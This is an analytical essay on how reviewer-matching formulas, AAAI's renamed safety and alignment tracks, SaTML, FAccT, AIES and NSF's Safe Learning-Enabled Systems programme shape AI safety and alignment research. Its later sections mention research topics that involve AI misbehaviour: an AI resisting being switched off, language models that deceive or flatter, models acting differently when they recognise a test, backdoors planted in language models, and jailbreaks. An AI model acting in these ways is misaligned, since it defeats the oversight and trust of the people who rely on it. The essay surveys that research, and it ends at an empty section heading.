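T compares the topics of the submission with those of the reviewer's past papers, and A compares their abstracts. K measures how well the paper's declared areas fit the reviewer's. The exponent b comes from the reviewer's bid: 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 0.67 for "in a pinch", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". Because the number in brackets lies between 0 and 1, an exponent below 1 raises it and an exponent above 1 lowers it. A pair with 0.5 in brackets scores 0.84 if the reviewer is eager and almost nothing if the reviewer is unwilling. A pair with 0 stays at 0, so an eager bid can't make up for a complete lack of expertise.

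Leyton-Brown and colleagues gave K, the subject-area match, as much weight as the two text measures together because authors and reviewers had supplied their subject areas themselves. About 40% of reviewers had left out some of the information that the scores required. If one text measure was missing, the other counted double and K kept half the weight. If both were missing, the score before bids was K alone. Low text scores turned out to carry little information, so when the final score fell below 0.15, the software replaced it with K, capped at 0.15, so that even a poor match would at least come from the right subject.

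To calculate K, the software gives each reviewer a mark for every area on the list. The reviewer's primary area gets 1 and secondary areas get 0.5. The software fills in areas that the reviewer never ticked by looking at related ones. An area under the same heading as the reviewer's primary area gets at least 0.4, for instance. It then computes

K = (p + ½q₁ + ¼q₂ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

where p is the reviewer's mark in the paper's primary area and q₁, q₂ and so on are the marks in its secondary areas, highest first. The primary area always outweighs all the secondary ones together. If an author names one secondary area, the primary area has two thirds of the weight.

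The software also scores reviewers using how often people tick two areas together, which can affect a small specialism differently from a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people and papers list "alignment", 2,000 list "language models" and 80 list both. An alignment reviewer then scores 80/100, or 0.8, for language models, while a language-model reviewer scores only 80/2,000, or 0.04, for alignment from this calculation. Leyton-Brown and colleagues wanted this asymmetry because a specialist usually knows the wider field, while someone in the wider field is less likely to know the specialism. Alignment researchers would therefore be plausible reviewers for many language-model papers, but few people outside alignment would look qualified to review alignment papers.

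*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports that NeurIPS 2016 also split the score equally between text and subject area, whereas AAAI 2022 gave subject area only a quarter of the weight. Organisers set these weights by hand after spot-checking a few matches. ICML's 2026 instructions to area chairs mention affinity scores and bids but don't specify a weight for the declared area.

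### One paper under two names

All the numbers in this example are invented. The paper is the earlier study of a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice, and its authors could reasonably declare it as "alignment" or "robustness". It needs two reviewers from a pool of four, none of whom has bid. The matching score gives equal weight to text and subject area, as at AAAI 2021.

| Reviewer and specialism | Text score | Area mark: alignment | Area mark: robustness | Match if "alignment" | Match if "robustness" |
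|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, reward learning | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.90** | 0.50 |
| Boris, scalable oversight | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | **0.75** | 0.50 |
| Chen, attacks on classifiers | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 | **0.80** |
| Dora, distributional shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | **0.75** |

As an alignment paper, it goes to Ana and Boris, for a total of 1.65, and as a robustness paper, it goes to Chen and Dora, for a total of 1.55. The text is identical, but the reviewers have different interests. Ana might ask why the chatbot gave patients dangerous advice when it had the right information, while Chen might ask whether a stronger attack would have got more than 300 harmful answers.

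The result depends on how much weight the declared area gets. With AAAI 2022's weights, three quarters for text and one quarter for area, the robustness version scores 0.70 with Chen, 0.65 with Ana and 0.63 with Dora. Ana's papers resemble the submission so closely that Ana now reviews both versions, and only the other reviewer changes.

A bid can have the same effect. If Ana reads the abstract and marks the robustness version "eager", Ana's match score under the 2021 weights rises from 0.50 to 0.84, and Ana takes Dora's place. The authors could also declare robustness as the primary area and alignment as the secondary one. Chen and Dora would still get the paper, but Dora's lead over Ana would shrink from 0.25 to about 0.03.

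A paper's reviewers also depend on the other submissions, because the software maximises the total match score for the whole conference. Suppose a second paper, on stickers that make cars misread road signs, also needs two reviewers, and each reviewer can take only one paper. The second paper's match is 0.9 with Chen, 0.6 with Dora, 0.2 with Boris and 0.1 with Ana. If Chen and Dora review the chatbot study, the total for the two papers is 1.85. If Ana and Boris review it, leaving Chen and Dora for the road-sign paper, the total is 2.50. The software therefore assigns the chatbot study to Ana and Boris, the alignment researchers, even though its declared area is robustness. When an area has too few reviewers, some of its papers may go to reviewers from other areas.

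In practice, a new name would often have a larger effect than in the table, because authors who reframe a paper usually rewrite the abstract too, which changes the text scores and probably the bids.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues worried about people who report false information to steer a paper to a particular reviewer, and they described filters for suspicious bids and conflicts of interest. An author who picks whichever of two accurate subject areas has friendlier reviewers would trigger neither filter, and doesn't seem to be breaking any rule.

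### The areas on offer

Authors can only choose from the subject areas a venue lists. The table compares the areas in ICML's 2026 call for papers, ICLR's 2026 list, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* (2025) and the list used in late November 2026 by ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by the ACL conferences.

| List | Nearest area for safety research | Where fairness belongs |
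|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Trustworthy machine learning | The same area |
| ICLR 2026 | Alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations | The same area |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Socio-technical aspects of AI | Probably the same area, though the list does not name it |
| EMNLP 2025 | Safety and Alignment in LLMs | Ethics, Bias, and Fairness |
| ACL Rolling Review, November 2026 | None by name | Ethics, Bias, and Fairness |

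ICML lists safety last among its seven examples of trustworthy machine learning, after reliability, causality, fairness, interpretability, privacy and robustness, and does not mention alignment. ICLR names alignment first, but in an area so broad that a reviewer who selects it may know only about privacy. EMNLP separated safety and alignment from ethics and fairness, as many researchers do.

NeurIPS lists 21 topics, and none of them names safety, alignment, robustness or fairness. "Socio-technical aspects of AI" would suit a study of how companies approve the release of a chatbot, but it would be an odd place for a new method of training a reward model, which could go under language models, reinforcement learning or deep learning instead. NeurIPS says that its list is incomplete and that it welcomes work that doesn't fit neatly. A conference's submission form may also offer different choices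 from its call for papers. The two differ at ICML, where the call lists "trustworthy machine learning" but accepted papers carry the area "social aspects", with subdivisions that include safety and security.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has 30 named areas, plus theme tracks that particular conferences propose, and authors must pick one to help it find an area chair and reviewers. In *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024), at least four areas cover the kinds of safety problems that Hendrycks and colleagues had gathered into a single field. Red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults, comes under language modeling. Adversarial attacks and calibration come under interpretability. Bias and toxicity in chatbots come under dialogue, and policy and governance come under ethics.

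According to that guide, ACL Rolling Review hoped to use the keywords to identify growing subtopics that might need their own area. In 2024 it had just added language modeling and human-centred language processing because many people had asked for them. It still had no area for safety by November 2026, although EMNLP had named one the year before.

The difference between the two lists matters because reviewing has two stages. ACL Rolling Review's reviewers and area chairs assess a paper, and its authors then commit it to a conference such as EMNLP, where senior area chairs make recommendations and the programme chairs decide. EMNLP organises its senior area chairs by area. If a conference has a safety area and ACL Rolling Review does not, safety specialists may make the final recommendation on a paper whose reviewers came from the language modeling or ethics areas.

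A paper's subject area normally affects who reviews it but not the acceptance criteria, whereas a special track, such as those AAAI has set up, can have its own criteria. Acceptance rates by area might still show whether some areas are harder to get into, but most official figures are totals. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, or 27.4% of submissions, and gives no breakdown by area. The EMNLP proceedings, *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025), report that the main conference accepted 1,811 of 8,174 papers, or 22.16%.

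EMNLP's programme chairs give separate figures only for that year's theme track, on links with other disciplines. The main conference accepted 41 of the 100 theme-track papers that authors committed to EMNLP after reading their reviews. Across all tracks, it accepted 1,811 of 4,512 committed papers, or 40%, so the theme track was no easier than the rest. The chairs call the 100 papers submissions, but the usual acceptance rate, which is just over half as high, also counts papers that were never committed. Rates for safety and fairness would need to be compared on the same basis, and even then a gap between two areas could come from the quality of the papers and not from the reviewers.

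### Where authors filed their papers at ICML 2026

Hugging Face, a site for datasets and models, hosts a list of accepted ICML 2026 papers with each paper's primary area and keywords. The primary areas are a poor guide to who is doing safety research.

"Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives" is about training language models on conflicting human preferences. One of its keywords is "AI Safety", but its authors filed it under large language models. Another paper, with "provable alignment" in its title, is about when two standard methods of training on preferences are equivalent. Its area is language, speech and dialogue, which counts as an application. Both papers belong to the line of research that Amodei, Christiano and colleagues began as safety work in 2017.

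"Dissect and Prune" is in the safety area. It presents a better detector of AI-generated images that still works on compressed or resized images. Two similar detectors of fake images are under computer vision.

Authors also disagreed about where to file papers on hallucination, in which a model makes things up. They chose safety for a method of provoking it, large language models for a method of reducing it in models that read images, and robustness for a method of detecting it in similar models. A paper on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, is under security. One paper in the "social aspects" area is about speeding up language models by switching off some of their internal activity.

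These examples don't show why authors chose a particular subject area. The paper on conflicting preferences may have been submitted outside the safety area to get reviewers who understood the training method, which would be a sensible reason. Other authors may have chosen the first area that seemed to fit. The list also leaves out rejected papers and the identities of reviewers, so it can't show whether the choice helped. But anyone who measured safety research at ICML by counting the papers in the safety area would include the image detector and miss the alignment paper.

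### Other meanings of "alignment"

Matching reviewers to papers by text alone avoids relying on declared areas, which are unreliable. But it has a particular drawback for alignment research, because machine learning researchers use the word "alignment" for several unrelated things. Besides its meaning in safety research, it can mean getting two kinds of data to correspond, or getting the internal representations of two models to match.

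ICML 2026 accepted a paper on "ECG-Report Alignment", which links recordings of a patient's heartbeat to doctors' written reports. Another paper aligns flat silhouettes of walking people with three-dimensional scans to recognise them by their gait. A third, with the keyword "Cross-modal Alignment", matches brain signals to pictures. In language processing, "alignment" can also mean pairing words or phrases in related texts, and ACL Rolling Review lists "word/phrase alignment" as a topic in semantics.

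How much this distorts the matching depends on the method. To compute the abstract score A, AAAI's system turns each word fragment in an abstract into a list of numbers and averages the lists. It then combines the results for the reviewer's three best-matching papers. In a simple average, "alignment" contributes the same numbers whether the paper is about heartbeats or human values, but the effect is probably small in a full abstract. If the word makes up 5 of 200 words, it accounts for a fortieth of the average, and words like "patient" and "signal" shift the average towards medicine. A single word should also have little effect on the topic score T, which depends on the mixture of topics in a reviewer's papers.

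The danger is greater when the surrounding words are also shared. "Turning Drift into Constraint: Robust Reasoning Alignment in Non-Stationary Multi-Stream Environments", another ICML paper, is about one model that learns from the reasoning of several others as their behaviour shifts. Its title contains both "robust" and "alignment", and it concerns large models, so its vocabulary overlaps with that of safety research. Someone skimming hundreds of titles during bidding could make the same mistake as the software.

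A declared area can correct such errors. Suppose an alignment researcher has a text score of 0.6 for the heartbeat paper and an area mark of 0. The match falls to 0.30 under AAAI 2021's weights, but only to 0.45 under AAAI 2022's. Giving text more weight therefore leaves organisers less protected against words with two meanings. Saveski and colleagues cite research showing that current text-matching methods make significant errors in predicting expertise, though that research was not specifically about the word "alignment".

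### Whether the choice changes the verdict

Saveski and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the declared area should count. AAAI 2022 assigned papers partly at random, so that dishonest reviewers could not be sure of getting their friends' papers. No reviewer had more than a 52% chance of getting any particular paper. This randomness let the researchers estimate what would have happened if the matching had weighted the declared area differently. If a reviewer had a 20% chance of getting a paper but would have had a 40% chance under different weights, that reviewer's report counts double in the estimate for those weights. For matches that could not have happened at AAAI 2022, they used statistical models or calculated upper and lower limits.

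They applied this to 8,450 papers and 3,145 senior reviewers, who had rated their own expertise on each paper from 0 to 5. The estimated expertise fell when text had a low weight and subject area a high one. Raising the weight on text above the three quarters used at AAAI 2022 had no clear benefit. Declared subject areas therefore seem to be a worse guide to what a reviewer knows than the reviewer's own papers. This is plausible for an area that covers alignment, fairness and privacy together. However, the measure depends on how accurately reviewers rated their own expertise, and it does not include the scores they gave to papers.

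Saveski and colleagues varied the weights for the whole conference but did not change any paper's declared area. No published experiment seems to have changed only the declared area. Such an experiment would be simple to design. Organisers could take papers that fit two areas, select reviewers for each paper once under each area without changing the text, and compare the scores. But this would require many extra reviews from reviewers who are already overloaded. Until someone does it, any effect of the declared area on a paper's scores is an inference.

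The first steps of the inference are well documented. The published formulas show that declaring a different area changes a paper's match scores, and a large enough change in the scores leads to different reviewers. Reviewers also disagree. As Leyton-Brown and colleagues recount, the 2014 NeurIPS conference had two separate committees review the same tenth of its submissions. The committees agreed on the strongest and weakest papers, but many borderline papers got in with only one committee.

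That experiment shows how much luck is involved, but it didn't test whether alignment researchers judge a paper differently from robustness researchers. Reviewers from the paper's own area could judge it more or less favorably, because they are more likely to see why the question matters and also more likely to know that someone has already answered it.

AAAI 2021 rejected 2,615 of 7,133 papers after two confident negative reviews, without giving the authors a chance to reply. Leyton-Brown and colleagues estimated that only 2.9% of these papers would have been accepted if they had received more reviews. They based the estimate on papers that advanced to the second round regardless of their scores, because a review was missing or a reviewer was unsure. The same system assigned the extra reviewers for those papers, using the same declared subject areas. The estimate therefore suggests that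 more reviews would rarely have changed the decision, but it doesn't show how the rejected papers would have done under another subject area.

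## Tracks and conferences founded under each name

A subject area on a submission form mainly affects who reviews a paper, but people who set up a special track or a separate conference also appoint chairs, who decide what is in scope and recruit reviewers. The founders can publish their own criteria, and the accepted papers usually appear together in the proceedings under the venue's name.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has run a special track for safety research at its annual conference since 2023, under three different names. Comparing the track's versions is close to a test of how a name affects a track, because the host conference stayed the same. But the chairs, topics and technology also changed.

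### "Safe and Robust AI", 2023

*AAAI-23 Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* (Jasour, 2022) announced the first version of the track on a mailing list for researchers who work on software agents. Ashkan Jasour of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory chaired the track with Chuchu Fan of MIT and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon.

AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* mostly uses the vocabulary of robotics and control engineering, and it mentions neither alignment nor human values. Its topics include safe control, decisions under uncertainty, anomaly detection, and formal methods such as verification. The chairs wanted AI algorithms with safety guarantees, and they also welcomed work that used AI to make other critical systems safer. They expected "fundamental contributions" that could handle the complexity of real applications.

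The AAAI (2023) proceedings contain 76 papers from the track. One is about traffic lights that learn to prevent collisions, another is about managing power networks, and several are about proving that a neural network withstands small changes to its input. The track also included alignment research, such as a paper on negative side effects, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate contributed a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Two years later they published another paper on the subject at AAAI, in a track called "AI Alignment".

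### "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI", 2024

For 2024, AAAI added "Responsible" to the track's name and kept nearly all of the old text. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* repeats the nine topics of 2023 and adds three: transparency and explanation, fairness, and problems specific to generative AI, such as hallucination and prompt injection. It also adds a fourth goal, "mechanisms for building responsible and trustworthy AI systems", so the organisers were now using four or five of the field's names at once. The three original chairs stayed, and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras joined them.

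AAAI added four keywords, for explainability and for the factuality, security and privacy of generative AI. The track also invited work on fairness, but there was no keyword for it. The track still accepted some fairness papers. *Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* (2024), AAAI's list of 109 accepted papers, includes work on fairer clustering and on fair policies for selecting people in several stages.

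### "AI Alignment", from 2025

The next change was much larger. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* has new text and topics, and five new chairs replaced all the 2024 chairs. They were Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman from MIT, Cem Anil and Joe Benton from the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio from Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

The list of topics no longer included formal methods, safe control, anomaly detection or uncertainty measurement. Robustness and interpretability remained, and the additions included reward modelling, scalable oversight, governance, evaluation and superintelligence. In 2024, one of the main AI conferences was inviting papers on how to control superintelligence, a topic Amodei and colleagues had set aside in 2016.

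Fairness was no longer a named topic, but the concerns behind "responsible" remained. The new chairs asked how to distribute the risks of AI fairly and how people affected by AI systems could help decide which values those systems follow.

AAAI also gave the alignment track four review criteria, which it described as slightly different from those of the main track:

- **Relevance:** whether the problem is central to developing safe and secure AI systems that are aligned with human values
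- **Literature:** whether the paper places itself within the field of AI alignment and discusses earlier approaches
- **Novelty:** whether it offers a new method, perspective or analysis
- **Evaluation:** whether the authors have tested the approach well enough to show that it helps to achieve or understand alignment

The first criterion protects alignment researchers from reviewers who see no connection between their problem and machine learning. The third also helps them, since a new analysis can count as much as a new method. The second makes authors cite one another, which helps a group of papers become a field, but it also makes submitting harder for outsiders. An engineer who had proved something useful about a robot's controller could have submitted the proof in 2023 with references only to control theory, but in 2025 would have had to read the alignment literature and explain where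 the proof fitted in.

The earlier study of a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice would have faced different demands each year. In 2023 it would have needed an argument that counting bad answers was a fundamental contribution to safe and robust AI. In 2024 it would have fitted easily under problems specific to generative AI. From 2025 it would have helped to focus on cases where the chatbot had the right information and still misled the patient.

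AAAI did not allow transfers between the alignment track and the main track, so if reviewers decided that a good paper in the alignment track wasn't really about alignment, its authors had to wait for another conference. Borderline work was therefore safer in the main track, where papers did not have to be about alignment. This may have kept some researchers out of the alignment track who would have been welcome there.

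AAAI does not explain a change of name in any of these calls. In 2024 it mentioned the "recent explosion of interest in generative AI", which accounts for the new topics but not obviously for the word "responsible". The 2025 call does not mention the earlier tracks, except in a leftover rule on submissions per person that still refers to "SRRAI", the abbreviation of the 2024 name. This reference suggests that AAAI regarded the alignment track as a replacement.

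The chairs were more open about wanting the new track to lead researchers to treat alignment problems as fundamental questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Unlike the safety researchers of 2016, they sought this recognition under the field's own name.

### The name settles

The AAAI (2025) call for the 2026 conference kept the topics and criteria. Hadfield-Menell and Sanneman continued as chairs with Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University, and the chairs from Anthropic and Mila left. AAAI (2026) kept the name "AI Alignment" for the February 2027 conference in Montreal, with Hadfield-Menell and Mitchell Gordon, also of MIT, as chairs.

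The name stayed the same while the contents changed considerably. "Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research" replaced "superintelligence", and includes the question of how people would notice that their oversight of such systems was failing. The number of keywords rose from 12 to 22. New ones cover prompt injection, manipulation, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear) and the validity of evaluations, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A fifth criterion, which would have helped the chatbot study, rewards datasets, benchmarks and tools that other researchers can build on.

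The track has also become more separate from the rest of the conference. In 2025 and 2026 each author could submit ten papers across the main track and the two special tracks combined. For 2027 AAAI excluded the alignment track from that limit. Researchers who have reached the limit can still submit there, which gives them a reason to call a paper "alignment" regardless of its subject. AAAI also describes early rejection as a main-track process, and the 2027 alignment timetable has no date for it.

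### What the track published

The papers differ somewhat from name to name, as their titles show. The table counts the titles that mention language models and those that contain some form of the word "align".

| Conference | Name of track | Papers | Titles mentioning language models | Titles with a form of "align" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2023 | Safe and Robust AI | 76 | 2 | 0 |
| AAAI 2024 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | 109 | 9 | 2 |
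| AAAI 2025 | AI Alignment | 66 | 20 | 19 |
| AAAI 2026 | AI Alignment | 106 | about 50 | about 40 |

The 2024 figures come from the list of accepted papers, which may differ slightly from the final proceedings. The 2025 figures come from the track's contents in the AAAI (2025) proceedings, and the 2026 figures come from the page *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

The share of titles about language models rose from under a tenth to almost a third when the track became "AI Alignment". The new name probably contributed, since the call for papers now included work on reward models and human preferences. But a growing share of AI research was about language models in those years anyway, and the share of titles rose again in 2026 without a change of name. The last column is even weaker evidence, because authors can add "alignment" to a title to suit the track.

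The drop from 109 papers to 66 could be due to the narrower name or to stricter reviewing. It is hard to tell which because AAAI does not give submission figures for the track. There is also no sign that alignment then grew faster than the rest of the conference. The track published about 60% more papers in 2026 than in 2025, while the number under review in the main track nearly doubled to about 23,000 (AAAI, 2026).

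Some researchers kept publishing the same kind of work. Alessio Lomuscio, who works on proofs that neural networks are robust, co-wrote three papers in the 2023 track and two in the 2025 track, although formal methods were no longer on the list of topics by 2025. Papers on bias also continued to appear, including one in 2025 on social bias in code written by language models and one in 2026 on bias against 93 stigmatised groups.

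The track did publish work that would have been hard to place under the earlier names. "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" (2025), by Stuart Russell and five co-authors, examines whether a machine that knows things its user does not will let the user switch it off. In 2026 the track published papers on scalable oversight, language models' capacity to deceive, and whether governments could detect developers who split up their computing to avoid regulation.

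Some other papers, judging by their titles, have no obvious connection with alignment. They include a study of exam questions written with the help of AI, a benchmark for Chinese essay writing and a method for diagnosing melanoma. "Shape-Realism Alignment Metric for No Reference 3D Shape Evaluation" uses "alignment" in an unrelated sense. Reviewers either interpreted the first criterion generously or found something relevant in the papers themselves.

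### SaTML, FAccT and AIES

Other researchers founded whole conferences. The engineering society IEEE held the first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in February 2023, the same month as AAAI's first safety track. Nicolas Papernot, who studies attacks on machine learning, co-founded it. The conference is small, with a few dozen papers in its first year, and accepts surveys and position papers as well as new results.

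SaTML's name combines two of the five labels, and alignment researchers have also taken part in the conference. Hadfield-Menell co-wrote "Toward Transparent AI", a survey of ways to examine the inside of neural networks, which appeared in the first proceedings. In 2024 the conference hosted a competition in which teams looked for backdoors that the organisers had planted in language models during training on human preferences. Both were clearly related to security or trust, but a paper on which values an AI system should have would be harder to publish there.

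The two main conferences on AI ethics both began in 2018. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), originally called FAT\*, grew out of workshops that Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt had started in 2014. The other is the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AAAI, which co-sponsors AIES, now also supports a separate alignment track, and a study of AI governance could go to either.

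The two ethics conferences are similar in size. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 937 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES, up to July 2025, for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). AIES had met seven times by then, an average of about 120 papers a year.

AIES differs from the AAAI tracks mainly in who runs it and who its papers are written for. According to the *Proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, its programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy, and authors are supposed to write for readers in all these fields. A paper on a new training method with a small gain on a benchmark would be a poor fit, however relevant it was to safety. The AIES (2026) call for papers includes worker surveillance, the environmental costs of AI, and "resistance, and refusal", meaning the case for not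 using AI systems at all. An engineering venue would have trouble finding reviewers for the last of these.

Safety researchers have still published at both conferences, usually in terms that suited the venue. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", by Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, appeared at AIES in 2019 and compared the problem of specifying an AI system's goals with that of writing a contract that covers every situation. "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems", which David Krueger wrote with many others, appeared at FAccT in 2023. Its title uses "harms", a familiar word at FAccT, rather than "existential risk". These papers show that both conferences accepted some safety research, but not how often reviewers rejected it.

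### Safety research without a conference of its own

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety when they compared the literature on AI ethics with that on AI safety. They took the ethics papers from the proceedings of AIES and FAccT, but had to collect the safety papers by hand. They began with 383 papers from an earlier review of theirs and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The sources included Anthropic, OpenAI, university centres and a series of ML safety workshops at NeurIPS.

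This affects which papers count as part of each field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a paper as AI ethics if one of two conferences had accepted it, whatever its topic, so "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" would count as ethics. They counted a paper as AI safety if they judged that it focused on safety. They left out work on particular applications, such as safe AI for electrical grids, so they would presumably have excluded the paper on power networks in AAAI's 2023 track, although the track had "safe" in its name. They acknowledge that their choice of organisations may have biased the collection.

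The finding describes the situation in July 2025, when data collection ended. AAAI had published its first alignment proceedings by then, but they came from a track within a general conference, not from a conference devoted to safety. SaTML wouldn't qualify either, since it also covers privacy and other subjects. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which holds its own conference, deliberately combines safety and ethics.

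The gap may exist partly because many safety researchers could manage without a conference. As Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note, the newest safety work often appears as preprints and blog posts. A researcher at an AI company can publish on the company's website and reach most of the relevant readers within a day. But universities expect peer-reviewed publications from doctoral students and junior academics, so the lack of a conference probably hurts them most. A field also needs these people to establish itself in universities.

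The best argument for a separate venue is the quality of its reviewers. Chairs who recruit their own committee don't have to depend on matching software to find the few alignment specialists in a general pool. The AAAI alignment track has such a committee, and a Lancaster University staff activity record, *Fourty-Seventh AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26)*, lists an appointment as one of the track's area chairs. Reviewers who know the field can also spot results that have already appeared on a blog.

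But specialists can share blind spots. If everyone on a committee accepts that superintelligence is a sensible subject, nobody will make an author defend it. The sceptics safety researchers most want to persuade are unlikely to attend a conference on safety alone, and its papers may never reach the engineers who could use them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of a similar problem at shared venues, where parallel tracks can let two groups talk past each other. A new conference also has no reputation. A hiring committee that knows little about alignment will recognise AAAI or NeurIPS, but might not know how to judge a two-year-old conference.

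A special track partly avoids this problem. Alignment papers at AAAI have specialist reviewers and criteria, but they still appear in the proceedings of a conference that AI departments know. AAAI (2025) gave them their own 586-page issue of those proceedings. But alignment researchers depend on AAAI, which can rename or abolish the track from one year to the next. Researchers in control and verification had a track in 2023, and most of their topics were gone from the call for papers two years later.

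## Funding programmes and the research each name made eligible

Conferences judge completed research, but funders decide earlier, while a laboratory is still working out which students it can pay and what they will study. A funder announces a programme in a solicitation, a published call that states what research is eligible. The definition in the solicitation matters more than the programme's name, as do the programme officers who decide whether a proposal fits that definition and the reviewers who score the proposal.

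### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was a $20 million call from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), split equally between 2023 and 2024. NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy, a private funder that had recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Good Ventures, a private foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. NSF planned to fund up to five Foundation projects and four Synergy projects at each deadline.

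Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the programme, a quarter of the planned total, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. NSF's description of the programme gives healthcare, criminal justice and finance as examples of places where an unsafe system could do damage. It uses terms close to those in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, such as extreme events, tail risks and monitoring for anomalies. Like that paper, it leaves out human extinction, the most contested motive for the research. It does not mention alignment either.

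NSF defined safety by the behaviour that developers must prevent, including obvious failures, such as wrong predictions and crashes, and silent ones. A model fails silently if it is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, or if it is "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last phrase describes misalignment without using the word, and it was the only mention of the subject. NSF's list of safety notions that a project might study named robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare events, safe generalisation and reliability under human error, but not misalignment. The list was open-ended, so a proposal on misaligned goals was still eligible.

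NSF also excluded proposals that made a system safer mainly by improving standard measures of performance, such as accuracy. A model that makes fewer mistakes when it reads X-rays will probably harm fewer patients, but a proposal to build one by raising its general accuracy would have been ineligible. Research on securing systems against adversaries was ineligible too, which ruled out most of AI security.

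NSF required applicants to state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, either mathematically or as something an experiment could measure, and why it was critical. Applicants also had to name the conditions under which the system would be safe, provide a technique for establishing how safe it was, and plan rigorous tests of that technique. NSF returned a proposal without review if it lacked any of four labelled sections on these points, or if a Synergy project included no experiments on an actual system.

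These rules were easier to meet in some disciplines than in others. Control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft and robots, often describe safety with a set S of acceptable states. For a drone flying indoors, S might contain every position at least half a metre from the ceiling. If x(t) is the drone's state at time t, the drone is safe when

x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0.

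An engineer could prove this for draughts up to a certain speed and then fly the drone to check. A researcher who suspected that a chatbot had learned to please people instead of informing them would have no such set to start from. They would first have to define which answers count as pleasing rather than informative, then persuade the reviewers that the definition was sound.

NSF's programme officers chose those reviewers. Each proposal usually goes to three to ten experts in its fields from outside the agency. NSF made the decisions, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe the process and read unattributed reviews. Applicants don't learn the reviewers' names either, so it is hard to check whether one discipline dominated the panels.

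### The first eleven awards

NSF announced the first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million in total. The table sorts them by main method. Several involve reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward.

| Main method | Awards | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Control and safe reinforcement learning | 4 | A supervisor that intervenes when a robot is about to act unsafely (Princeton); reinforcement learning with safety guarantees (Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State); autonomous systems that adapt to unknown obstacles (Illinois, South Carolina); trade-offs between safety and learning in unknown environments (Pennsylvania, Berkeley) |
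| Robustness and stress testing | 3 | Detecting unfamiliar data (Wisconsin); power systems during rare events (Virginia Tech, Berkeley); rare scenarios that make self-driving cars fail (Virginia) |
| Formal verification | 2 | Reinforcement learning guided by precise specifications (Pennsylvania); safety assessment of autonomous systems (Nebraska, Augusta) |
| Language and other generative models | 2 | Theory of checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT (Harvard); verifying and enforcing constraints on what a model generates (UCLA, Illinois) |

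The classification relies on NSF's short summaries, and several projects could go in another row. The UCLA project also involves verification, for example.

Only two of the 11 summaries describe aims close to alignment. The Harvard team wanted theoretical assurance that AI systems will not stray from their intended behaviour, and the UCLA team hoped, among other benefits, to align AI with human values. None of the summaries mentions reward hacking or a system that has learned the wrong goal.

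*Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a February 2025 workshop of the programme's researchers. Most came from control theory, formal methods or research on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software). Members of one robotics laboratory worked on two of the first 11 awards, according to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023).

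This pattern may have arisen because reviewers preferred such work, the call's requirement for guarantees suited it, or few alignment researchers applied. The call came out only three months after ChatGPT, when language model safety was a newer subject in universities. Nobody can tell which explanation matters most without seeing the rejected proposals.

The workshop's organisers also invited researchers in machine learning theory and language processing to get other perspectives. Alur and colleagues sorted the participants' definitions of safety into three kinds, concerning a system's states, its attackers and the people who deal with it. One of the workshop's four groups focused on attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded from the programme. The participants also thought that a model that gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe, an idea alignment researchers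 would recognise, but they did not mention reward hacking in their proposed research agenda.

### After the programme closed

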